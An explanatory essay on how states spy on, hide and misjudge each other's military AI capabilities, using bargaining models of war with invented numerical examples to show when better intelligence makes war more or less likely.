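# Espionage, Counter-Espionage and What States Know About Each Other's Military AI

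## What states try to hide about military AI, and why it matters for war

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and intelligence services, for tasks ranging from sorting satellite photographs to steering drones and breaking into computer networks. Espionage is the secret collection of information another state wants to keep to itself, and counter-espionage is whatever a state does to detect, block or mislead the collectors. Both matter to governments because a state needs some estimate of how strong the other side is before it decides whether to bargain, threaten or fight. During the Cold War, analysts could base much of that estimate on things they could count, such as missiles and bombers, but they can count far less of a state's military AI.

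Can a rival see how good a state's military AI is, and can the state hide it? If the rival does see it, does war become more likely or less?

States that understand each other's strength may be less likely to blunder into war. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports a study in which information gathering was the only use of AI judged likely to reduce tension, because it cuts uncertainty and lets each side check the other's claims. But Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior US national security figures, warn that good information can also be dangerous, because a state may learn that it can win a war.

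### What there is to see

"Military AI capability" is a loose phrase, because a state can lead in one part of it and trail in another. The capability can be split into six layers: chips and data centres, model weights, algorithms and training methods, data, integration into forces, and tested performance.

Chips and data centres, which supply the computing power (or "compute") for AI, are the easiest layer to see from outside. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, which is a big building with a heavy power supply. But a chip count is hard to interpret. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, gives the example of American analysts who watch China stockpile high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are really for a nationwide cloud service. Pruet and colleagues suggest better measures than a chip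 count. One is the rate at which a country can keep its models producing output of a given quality. Another is the delay between a government's decision to commandeer computing for a national purpose and the moment that capacity comes online. Photographs show neither. A country with fewer chips but closer ties between its computing industry and its army might have a shorter delay than one rich in commercial data centres.

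Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are files, so they are almost invisible from outside. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps writes that inspectors could see and count nuclear hardware, whereas a state can copy code, conceal it or disclose only the parts it chooses. Some developers publish their weights, and AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese firms increasingly do so, but a government that adapts a published model can still keep its own version secret.

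Algorithms and training methods stay out of sight until a finished product appears. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had reportedly built with much less money and infrastructure than American developers were using. Its engineers credited better algorithms, among other things. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a press report quoted in the AI Frontiers commentary. They found out because DeepSeek released the model, and a military laboratory would have much less reason to announce a similar advance.

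Data are nearly as hard to observe. Outsiders may learn that a navy has recorded years of sonar, but only the navy knows how much of it is clean enough to train on.

Outsiders can partly see how a state integrates AI into its forces, because units exercise in the open and ministries buy equipment, but it is much easier to see that soldiers have a system than to judge how well they use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well an organisation absorbs it, and compared an unprepared one to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the Kreps and colleagues volume, makes the same point about drones. Even if an AI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, people would still have to build factories, make thousands of small decisions about production,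 and then make thousands more to turn the drones into something a unit can fight with. Stealing the idea would therefore tell a spy rather little about the army.

A state can keep a system's tested performance secret while trials stay on a closed range, but using the system in battle reveals its performance, at least to the enemy. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars now serve as testing grounds for AI, that capabilities proven there are already spreading, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already run a network for exchanging what they learn. Their assessment is qualitative, based on case studies and earlier literature. Judging a rival's strength from somebody else's war also remains difficult, because a system that beat one army's jamming may fail against another's.

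Weapons research has so far needed many human scientists, and Pruet and colleagues observe that this need set the pace of progress and gave other states some view of it. If AI makes the discoveries, a breakthrough could happen inside a small data centre that rivals essentially cannot see into. Their example is the detection of submarines, which three NATO countries and Russia use to hide part of their nuclear missiles. If AI sped up progress in that field tenfold by 2030, a navy would make a century's worth of progress in a decade, and a rival might have nothing to photograph until the sensors went into the water. They present this as a scenario and concede that, when they wrote, there were very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

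### Secrets, and questions nobody has answered

Some of what a rival does not know is private information, which the other state has about its own strength or will to fight. The rest is shared uncertainty about things neither side knows. The two are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

Suppose a navy tests a swarm of AI-controlled attack drones, and its engineers report that seven out of ten reached their targets. This figure is private information, because the navy knows it and its rival does not. A spy can steal the report, and then both sides know. But if the navy has never tested the swarm in a storm with the rival's newest jammers running, its own admirals don't know how the swarm would do in those conditions, and there is no report for the spy to steal.

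Each time a state runs a new test on its military AI, it turns some of the uncertainty it shared with its rivals into private information it can hide. But a state may underrate its own model if it tests it with too little computing. Reasoning models use extra computing on a problem before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks that look impossible with little computing become achievable with enough of it. A thief who stole the model's weights and had more chips to run them could end up knowing more about the model than its owner does.

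Other questions cannot be tested at all. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of a disarming first strike, an attack that aims to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the attack for real. He does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

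Network intrusion can give a rival knowledge about a state's strength that the state itself lacks. If hackers have planted code in an air-defence network, their government knows that the network may fail, but the generals who depend on it do not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that its systems are compromised, with both sides believing they have a good chance of winning. Fearon thinks the effect might run the other way, because commanders who cannot rule out an intrusion should lose confidence in their ability to carry out almost any complex operation. That would make war slightly less likely if both sides are about equally exposed. The disagreement is over whether leaders suspect their own systems.

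Shared uncertainty can affect two governments differently, because each may fill the same gap with a different guess. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the strategy of AI competition, describes how military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians within a single government understand the uncertainty differently. Governments differ from each other even more, and what one side regards as sensible hedging looks to the other like aggression. Karl Mueller goes further in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, arguing that whether states attack each other over AI depends more on leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is than on how close the rival actually is.

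### How spies work, and what they are after

Spies have several ways of getting at these layers, and each way suits some layers better than others.

| Means | How it works | What it reaches best |
|---|---|---|
| Human agents | Insiders pass on what they see, hear or can copy | Training methods, plans, test results |
| Network intrusion | Hackers enter computers and take files | Weights, code, data, test reports |
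| Satellites | Cameras and other sensors watch sites from orbit | Data centres, deployments, exercises |
| Public sources | Analysts read papers, tenders and company releases | Purchases, research directions, some integration |
| Distillation | A developer trains its own model on another model's outputs | Abilities of any model it can query |

Distillation differs from the other methods because it requires only a model's answers, not access to the rival's files. Training on those answers gives the copier some of the original's abilities without its weights. Distillation is therefore of little use against a military model that outsiders cannot query.

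AI may also help states work out secrets without stealing them. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world. AI might infer many social secrets from patterns in how people and institutions behave. People have uncovered a technological secret this way without AI. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until outsiders worked it out independently and published it. A capable enough AI could shorten such delays, though Pruet and colleagues leave open whether it will. They add that AI could also make a rival's newest secrets harder to detect, for the reason the submarine case illustrates.

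States may spy on a rival's military AI to learn how strong the rival is, to copy its strength, or to gain access for sabotage. Measuring a rival improves a government's estimate but leaves the rival's power unchanged, while copying changes the balance of power. Mueller suggests that China might deliberately let American firms reach advanced AI first, collect the results by espionage, and count on being better at using them, in which case attacking those firms would be counterproductive for China. Gaining access for sabotage is preparation for an attack, and Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them.

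A single operation can help a state assess a rival's military AI, steal it and prepare to sabotage it. A thief who steals a model's weights can learn how good the model is and also use it. Hackers who enter a network to read test reports may be able to stay and do damage later. AI Frontiers describes a fine line between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to reach the goal first, and a victim that finds an intruder has to guess the purpose. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy as part of keeping the peace. The commentary doubts that rivals can count on the same leeway over AI, where the secrets a spy sees may be so valuable to copy.

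States can protect their military AI secrets by deception as well as by blocking access. A state that fears sabotage has a motive to look weaker than it is, and the same commentary includes a scenario in which China spreads false information for this purpose, possibly with AI's help. Spies therefore have trouble trusting evidence that a rival lags behind, since a rival that was ahead would have reason to plant it.

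### How secrecy and exposure can each lead to war

Hiding a military strength can lead to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same strait. Both would lose ships, money and lives in a war, so some division of the strait would leave each better off than fighting, and a sensible division would roughly follow what each could expect to win. Now suppose A has a secret AI system that can find B's submarines. A knows it would win, and asks for most of the strait. B judges A's strength by its ships, finds the demand absurd and refuses. A can announce that it has something new, but a weaker state that was bluffing would make the same announcement, so B has little reason to believe it. A demonstration would convince B, but it would also let B change how its submarines operate, and A would lose its advantage. So A keeps the system secret and fights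 for something that B would have conceded had it known. Fearon gave the classic account of this reasoning in a 1995 paper on why rational states go to war.

A's submarine finder is what political scientists call a clandestine capability. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines these as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective, and describes the problem of getting political benefit from a secret without allowing the countermeasures that would neutralise it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states are more likely to signal such a capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could respond with countermeasures. Much of military AI seems not to meet the second condition. A hidden way into an air-defence network, for example, is useless once the owner learns of it and closes it. If that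 is typical, the capabilities that stay secret will tend to include ones the rival most needs to know about to judge the military balance correctly.

Exposure can also cause war. Suppose B's spies find the submarine system and learn that A's next version will be far better. B now knows that whatever deal it strikes this year, A will be able to demand more next year. A may promise not to, but nothing would hold A to the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise not to exploit its future strength. Accurate intelligence has therefore given B a reason to attack while it still can. Spying could also lead A to attack. If A's agents discover a hole in B's defences that B cannot close quickly, A may decide that it can take the strait.

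Kreps nevertheless thinks ignorance is the greater danger. She argues that the risky period is the one before very advanced AI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. Moderately visible progress, through published evaluations or computing footprints that others can track, would in her view make expectations more stable. Her argument is more convincing when visibility reveals a rough balance than when it reveals a large and growing lead.

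*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) poses a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If adversaries can copy the project's work through espionage, they may keep pace. If they cannot, the project may provoke them to intervene militarily. Rendall and colleagues doubt that intervention would come easily. They argue that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. They think intervention would be more likely if the rival's AI were evidently improving explosively. Spies who could measure a project's progress but not copy its work would leave their government behind and certain that it was behind.

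## Bargaining models: when spying prevents a war and when it starts one

The quarrel over the strait, in which one state hides its ability to find submarines and fights for something its rival would have conceded, can be described with a formal model. Such a model specifies what each state wants, what it knows and what moves it can make, and is used to work out what each would do if it pursued its aims consistently. The result is not evidence that real governments behave this way, but it can reveal unstated conditions, including several behind the common-sense claim that better intelligence makes war less likely.

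### Why some deal beats fighting

Much of this work starts from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If war is costly, as in the strait example, some settlement should suit both sides better than fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from reaching such a settlement, not just that a state wanted the territory or expected to win.

Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing a stake of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured in the same units as the stake, so A can expect p − cA from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − cB. A prefers a deal to war if it gets more than p − cA, and B prefers a deal to war if A gets less than p + cB. Every division between those two points is better for both than war, and Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its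 width is cA + cB, so the range cannot be empty as long as war costs both sides something.

In his example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The result needs three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a sure half. The stake must also be divisible. Fearon considers divisibility a weak point in principle, since two princes cannot easily share a throne, but he notes that states can usually add money or concessions on other matters to a deal.

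### Why states miss the deal

The range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example are sure of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80.

Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that two fully rational states with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so disagreement must come from private information. But each state ought to realise that its estimate leaves out whatever the other is hiding, and both would gain by pooling what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each state wants a good deal as well as peace, and wanting a good deal gives it reasons to misrepresent its strength. It may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare.

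He shows the effect in a model with one move each. A takes some part of the stake, and B either accepts or goes to war. A does not know how much B minds the cost of fighting. If A takes more, it gains more if B gives in, but B is more likely to fight. Unless A's own costs are large, A's best choice carries some risk of war. Neither side has made a mistake in reasoning, and they may even agree exactly on who is stronger, because A's doubt about B's willingness to fight is enough to create the risk.

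Letting B speak first does not help, because a bluffer would make the same announcement. Fearon proves that, in his model, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. He finds the same problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

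A state can make itself more believable by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and staking a leader's standing at home on a threat. These signals leave some danger of war and can increase it, since mobilising an army is convincing partly because it might start the war. Most of them show that a state is willing to fight, so a rival would learn little from them about how well a hidden AI system works.

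Spying bears most directly on Fearon's first explanation for war, private information, because a spy can sometimes obtain information that B cannot credibly announce. His second main explanation, the commitment problem, can lead to war even when neither side has secrets.

### Adding a spy

The numbers below are an invented illustration. Nobody has measured anything like them for a real pair of states.

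A and B are bargaining over a stake worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. B may be weak, in which case it would win a war with probability 0.3, or it may have a secret AI advantage and win with probability 0.6. Only B knows which. A makes one offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as war. A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, and a strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A's two sensible offers are therefore 0.5, which either kind of B accepts, and 0.2, which only a weak B accepts. An offer in between would give a weak B more than it needs and still be too little for a strong one.

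If A offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights. A wins that war with probability 0.4 at a cost of 0.1, so its expected payoff from war is 0.3. If q is A's estimate of the probability that B is strong, A's expected payoff from the low offer is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.8 − 0.5q. This is more than 0.5 when q is below 0.6, so A then offers 0.2 and risks war. When q is above 0.6, A offers 0.5.

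Now give A a spy who reports "strong" or "weak" and is right 80% of the time.

In the first case, A puts the chance that B is strong at 0.4. Without the spy, A offers 0.2 and war follows whenever B is strong, so the chance of war is 0.40. With the spy, A receives a "strong" report with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. That report raises A's estimate to 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73, and A offers 0.5. A "weak" report lowers the estimate to 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.14, and A offers 0.2. War now happens only when B is strong and the spy reports that it is weak, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, four-fifths lower than without the spy.

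In the next example, A puts the chance of a strong B at 0.7. Without a spy, A is cautious and offers 0.5, and there is no war. With a spy, A stays cautious after a "strong" report. A "weak" report arrives with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 and lowers A's estimate to 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.37. This is below 0.6, the level under which A gambles, so A offers 0.2. In 0.14 of all cases the report is "weak" but B is strong, and they fight. The spy has raised the risk of war from 0 to 0.14.

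A perfect spy would remove the risk in both cases, because A would offer a strong B 0.5 and a weak B 0.2, and neither would have reason to refuse. The road to perfection is uneven, though:

| How often the spy is right | Chance of war if A's first estimate is 0.4 | Chance of war if A's first estimate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No spy | 0.40 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.40 | 0.245 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.035 |
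| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The jumps occur where A begins to act on the reports. An A that starts with an estimate of 0.4 ignores any spy who is right less than about 69% of the time, since even a "strong" report would not raise its estimate above 0.6. A more cautious A, which starts at 0.7, begins to act on reports when the spy is right about 61% of the time. At that point its risk jumps to about 0.27, the highest it reaches, and then declines as the spy becomes more accurate.

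This matters for AI used in both spying and counter-espionage. If AI raises the accuracy of a state's spies from 65% to 95%, the risk of war falls in both columns. If it gives a cautious state its first half-reliable picture of a rival, the risk rises. Better counter-espionage can also do harm, because cutting a spy's accuracy from 95% to 65% leaves a cautious rival with reports that it still believes but that are wrong far more often.

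A would want the spy in either case. The spy raises A's expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.628 if A's first estimate is 0.4, and from 0.50 to 0.544 if it is 0.7. A therefore gains more at 0.7, where spying creates a risk of war, than at 0.4, where it nearly removes one. The gain at 0.7 comes from a weak B's share. Without the spy, a cautious A gives a weak B 0.5 by mistake, and the spy reduces that to an average of 0.26. A strong B expects 0.5 whatever the spy reports.

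A state with a weak military AI programme has the most to lose from exposure. But if a state guarded its secrets only when it was weak, its secrecy would reveal the weakness, so it has reason to guard them at all times. Heavy secrecy is therefore poor evidence that a programme is any good.

### States that create their own secrets

In the illustration, B's strength is given, but real states choose what to build and how much to let others see. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no private information. Each invests in military capacity, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight a war whose payoffs depend on what each has built. Across a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about how much capacity they have, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war. Meirowitz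 and Sartori offer this as an explanation of why states spend so much on secrecy and why they so often disagree about the balance of strength.

The same invented numbers, slightly extended, illustrate why. (This is a simplification, not their model.) Suppose B starts out weak but can secretly build the AI system at a cost of 0.1. If A were certain that B had built it, A would offer 0.5, and B would do better to accept the offer without building. If A were certain that B had not built it, A would offer 0.2, and B would do better to build the system and fight, which is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. So A cannot be certain either way, and in the only stable outcome both sides are unpredictable. B builds with probability 0.6, the level at which A is indifferent between its two offers. A makes the low offer one time in three, which leaves B expecting 0.4 whether it builds or not. War breaks out when B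 has built and A makes the low offer, which happens with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, even though neither side had a secret at the start.

The extension also changes the conclusion about spying. Suppose A again has a spy who is right 80% of the time. A believes a "strong" report and offers 0.5. After a "weak" report, A must be indifferent between the low offer and 0.5, or the equilibrium breaks down as before. A is indifferent when B builds six times out of seven. A then makes the low offer after five in every twelve "weak" reports, so the chance of war is 6/7 × 0.2 × 5/12, or about 0.07, down from 0.2. Better spies lower it further, and with a perfect spy B always builds, A always offers 0.5, and they never fight.

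When B's arming responds to A's spying, spying no longer raises the risk of war, but B builds more often because a visible weapon reliably earns concessions. The earlier result, that spying can make war more likely when A is cautious, depended on a fixed chance that B was strong. If a ministry can order and pay for a military AI advantage, the model in which B's arming responds to spying fits better. If the advantage depends on a laboratory happening to find a better method, the chance that B is strong is closer to fixed, and a cautious A again has to worry that imperfect spying will make war more likely.

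States also choose how much to learn about themselves. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that does not know its own strength and can pay to find out in secret, through military exercises, weapons tests or a proxy conflict. Its rival then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether the state ran a test or what it learned. Many military AI secrets would come from this kind of self-testing, though it is different from spying on the rival.

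The first result is that an aggressive offer provokes testing. If the rival believes that the state has not tested, it will offer the bare minimum that an untested state would accept. The state then has the most reason to test, because a good result would lead it to refuse, and a slightly more or less generous offer would make the right choice clearer without a test.

The second result is that the risk of war is highest when testing is moderately expensive. The state then tests only some of the time, and the rival cannot tell whether it faces an informed opponent. If tests are cheap, the state always runs them and the rival allows for this in its offer, but some risk of war remains. If tests are very expensive, nobody runs them, both sides are equally uninformed, and there is no war. In one set of values that Gibilisco and colleagues use for a chart, where war costs each side a quarter of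 the stake, their formulas give a 1 in 6 chance of war when testing is cheap. The chance rises to 1 in 3 as testing gets more expensive, then drops to zero once testing is too expensive to be worthwhile.

Testing can also prevent war. When uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, the rival prefers to make a low offer and risk rejection. A state that has tested itself and got a disappointing result will accept that offer, but an untested state will reject it. The danger here is that the rival makes an offer meant for a state that has tested itself but faces one that has not.

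If AI and simulation make it cheaper for armed forces to test their own systems in private, then in the model states may at first move from peaceful shared ignorance into the risky middle range. It also matters if a spy discovers that a rival has run a big secret trial, even without learning the results, because the rival's willingness to accept an offer now depends on what the trial showed.

### Whether to show a secret weapon

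A strong B might be able to prove its advantage. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, contends that soldiers and leaders have historically found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. If he is right, the difficulty of being believed cannot explain much secrecy about strength. That leaves the other reason to hide the submarine finder, which is that revealing it makes it less effective.

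Using the invented numbers, suppose a strong B expects A to offer only 0.2, so that B's alternative to revealing its AI system is a war worth 0.5 to B. If B revealed the system and A could do nothing in response, a settlement would save the 0.2 that the two would lose by fighting, and an even split of that saving would give B 0.6. But if A could adapt its forces after seeing the system and cut B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45, the same even split would give B only 0.45, and B would do better to stay silent and fight. With these numbers, B stays silent whenever revealing the system would lower its chance of winning by more than 0.1. Green and Long's finding about countermeasures fits this reasoning.

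The bargaining model helps explain Fearon's best historical example, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Before the war, Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, as did most European observers. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to well over 1. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria in a series of proposals in 1903, largely because it did not think Japan would dare to fight.

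Japan's intelligence service was far superior to Russia's and had given Japan a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region. Japan also knew how much its own little-tested army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians who have examined the case closely think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

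Japan's excellent spying did not prevent its war with Russia, and arguably made it possible. Better Russian knowledge of Japan might have prevented the war, because Russia was overestimating itself and refusing to compromise. In a bargaining model, a spy reduces the risk of war by informing the side whose mistaken offer or refusal would cause it. If the other side gets better intelligence, it may only learn how to win.

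Fearon wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory of how concealed capabilities and strategy lead to disagreements about power, and he claimed only that the link was plausible. Meirowitz and Sartori's paper fills part of that gap by showing why states would create uncertainty about their power.

### Is war a coin toss?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts most of Fearon's reasoning and concludes from it that nobody can predict which crises will end in war. If private information and the incentive to bluff are what lead states to war, they are necessary but not sufficient, since plenty of states have secrets, bluff and stay at peace. Some further fact must separate the crises that end in fighting from those that do not. If the states could see that fact, they would allow for it in their offers, and it would no longer cause a war. If they couldn't see it, it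 could not have influenced their decisions. That leaves only factors nobody could have predicted, which statisticians put in the error term of an equation.

Gartzke compares bargaining to a poker game in which an official burns part of every player's winnings after each round. Everyone would therefore rather settle immediately, and they keep playing only because they cannot see each other's cards.

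Gartzke supports the argument with a version of the $100 game. A has a fighting cost of $20. B's cost lies somewhere between zero and an upper limit, with every value equally likely, and only B knows it. In his proof, A demands the most that a B with the average cost would accept. Any B with a below-average cost rejects the demand, so war breaks out half the time. He concludes that even a researcher who identified the dangerous crises perfectly would predict which of them became wars about as well as a coin toss.

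The fifty-fifty figure is wrong because it ignores A's own cost of fighting. If B's cost could be as high as $50, Gartzke's rule has A demand $75, which leads to war half the time and gives A an average of $52.50. The formula in the appendix to Fearon's article has A demand $65, which leads to war only 30% of the time and gives A an average of $54.50. If B's cost could be no higher than $20, A's best demand would carry no risk of war. The risk depends on what war costs and how uncertain A is about B's cost, both of which an outsider might study.

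The rest of the argument still holds after the correction. In the spying illustration, the situation carries a 14% risk of war, and neither A nor anyone who shares A's information can tell whether this particular "weak" report is false. Gartzke also accepts that revealing part of the truth lowers the risk. If some weak states identify themselves, A can bargain with them safely and make better offers to the rest. He expects theory to be most useful for identifying the states that will stay at peace.

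A single crisis proves very little about whether AI-assisted spying makes war more or less likely. A leaked secret might calm one crisis and a false report might lead to shooting in another, but the same conditions could have produced the opposite outcome in each. Gartzke thinks that only large samples that include cases where war did not happen can test such claims.

### What the models leave out

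In the illustration A knows that its spy is right 80% of the time, but real governments may badly misjudge how far to trust a source. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 90% chance that B is strong. If the spy reports that B is weak, A should lower its estimate only to 0.69 and still offer 0.5. If A wrongly believes that the spy is right 95% of the time, it lowers its estimate to 0.32 and offers 0.2. A's misplaced confidence alone raises the true overall chance of war from 0 to 0.18. A government that adopts a new AI system for sifting intelligence before it knows the system's error rate could make the same mistake.

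Fearon raises an objection to his own account of how states misjudge each other's strength. If private information about strength drove crises, diplomats' papers should show leaders concluding from a rival's stubbornness that it must be stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's *willingness* to fight. He suggests that bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work through complicated problems, may be a more important source of disagreement about power than secrets are.

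Domestic politics breaks another assumption, that a state is one actor that bears the losses from its own wars. Leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. If A's leader personally bears none of the 0.1 in the illustration, the low offer is worth 0.8 − 0.4q to the leader, who prefers to gamble whenever the chance of a strong B is below 0.75 instead of 0.6. The A that started at 0.7 and was cautious now gambles without any spy, and the chance of war is 0.7. The spy's report also has to pass through an intelligence agency, whose officials may have their own views about whether the country should fight.

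The omission that matters most for military AI is shared uncertainty. Suppose B's AI system has never been in combat, and nobody, including B, knows whether it will give B a 0.3 or a 0.6 chance of winning. If both sides think the two are equally likely, they agree on 0.45, and both prefer any deal that gives B between 0.35 and 0.55 to war. Their uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal as long as they share the same estimate. But if A's analysts settle on 0.3 and B's analysts settle on 0.6 from the same evidence, B will not take less than 0.5 and A will not give more than 0.4, so no deal is acceptable to both.

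Spying does not solve this. A's agents could steal every document B has and learn that B sincerely expects to win with probability 0.6. In the strict theory, this would give A reason to doubt its own analysts. In practice, A may conclude that B is fooling itself, and as long as A trusts its own estimate of 0.3, it will prefer war to offering 0.5. Fearon treats cases where experts draw different conclusions about new technology from the same facts as failures of rationality, and so outside his theory. Such disagreement may be the norm for weapons that nobody has used in a major war.

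## Models of preventive attack, arms racing and inspection

In the bargaining examples, a perfect spy removed the risk of war because once A knew how strong B was, it could make an offer B would accept. A perfect spy doesn't help in the same way when the balance of power is about to shift. Even if two states agree on who would win a war today and who would win one next year, the state that is about to become relatively weaker may still attack.

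### Promises a stronger rival will break

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how a shift in power can lead to war when the rising state cannot commit to keeping its promises. A state that is temporarily stronger could take a good share of whatever is in dispute by fighting. To keep the peace, its weaker rival must offer at least as much, and if it can't hand everything over at once, it has to promise some of it for later. Once the rival has grown strong, it may want to break the promise, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, it will. The stronger state foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

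In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, A and B divide a stake worth 1 in each of five periods. They are evenly matched and split it in half, so peace gives A 0.5 a period, or 2.5 in all. A war settles the division for all remaining periods and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. Fighting now therefore gives A 0.4 a period, or 2.0 in all.

Suppose B has an AI programme that will succeed at the end of the first period and cut A's chance of winning a war to 0.2. After that, A could get only 0.1 a period by fighting, so B can push A's share down to 0.1 without a war. If A does nothing, it gets 0.5 in the first period and 0.1 in each of the next four, for a total of 0.9. A does better by attacking immediately, even though each side knows everything about the other.

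B would like to buy A off, but even giving A the whole stake in the first period would leave A with 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, less than the 2.0 it expects from war. To make up the difference, B would have to promise A generous shares later, when B will have no reason to give them.

A slower change would make a deal possible. Suppose A's prospects in war fall from 0.4 a period to 0.3 in the second period, 0.2 in the third and 0.1 after that. B can now give A 0.8 in the first period, 0.6 in the second, 0.4 in the third and 0.1 in each of the last two. A ends up with 2.0, the same as it would get from war, and it never gains by fighting. B's concessions shrink as its strength grows, so it never has to give more than it is willing to give at the time. If AI compresses decades of weapons research into a few years, as in the submarine scenario that Pruet and colleagues describe, there may be too little time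 for payments like these.

### When the programme is only suspected

A will rarely be certain that a programme exists. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B has a secret programme that will succeed. Waiting is worth 2.5 to A if there is no such programme and 0.9 if there is one, so on average it is worth 2.5 − 1.6q. Attacking is worth 2.0, so A attacks when q is above about 0.31.

Now give A a spy who reports whether B has a programme.

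| How often the spy is right | Chance of war if A's first estimate is 0.2 | Chance of war if A's first estimate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No spy | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Without a spy, A stays at peace if it initially puts the chance that B has a programme at 0.2, and attacks if it puts that chance at 0.4. With a perfect spy, A attacks exactly when B has a programme, so the chance of war rises from 0 to 0.2 in the first column and falls from 1 to 0.4 in the second. A spy who is right 80% of the time makes war more likely than a perfect spy does in both columns, because some of the alarms are false. In the first column, half of the attacks would hit a B that had no programme.

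Some risk remains even with a perfect spy, because A may learn that no deal will hold. A would still want the spy, who raises A's expected payoff from 2.18 to 2.40 if A starts at 0.2 and from 2.0 to 2.3 if A starts at 0.4.

Knowing when a rival's weapons programme will succeed can delay an attack. Suppose A knows that B's programme will succeed at the end of the third period. A then does best to keep the peace for two periods and attack in the third, for a total payoff of 2.2, and another solution might be found in the meantime. If A thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that the programme will be ready at the end of the first period instead, it attacks immediately. Bas and Coe studied a related model in 2016, in which a strong state gets an unclear signal about a rival's weapons programme. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager,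 2023) reports their main finding, that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of the programme. A spy service that can estimate when a programme will be finished may do more for peace than one that can only confirm that it exists.

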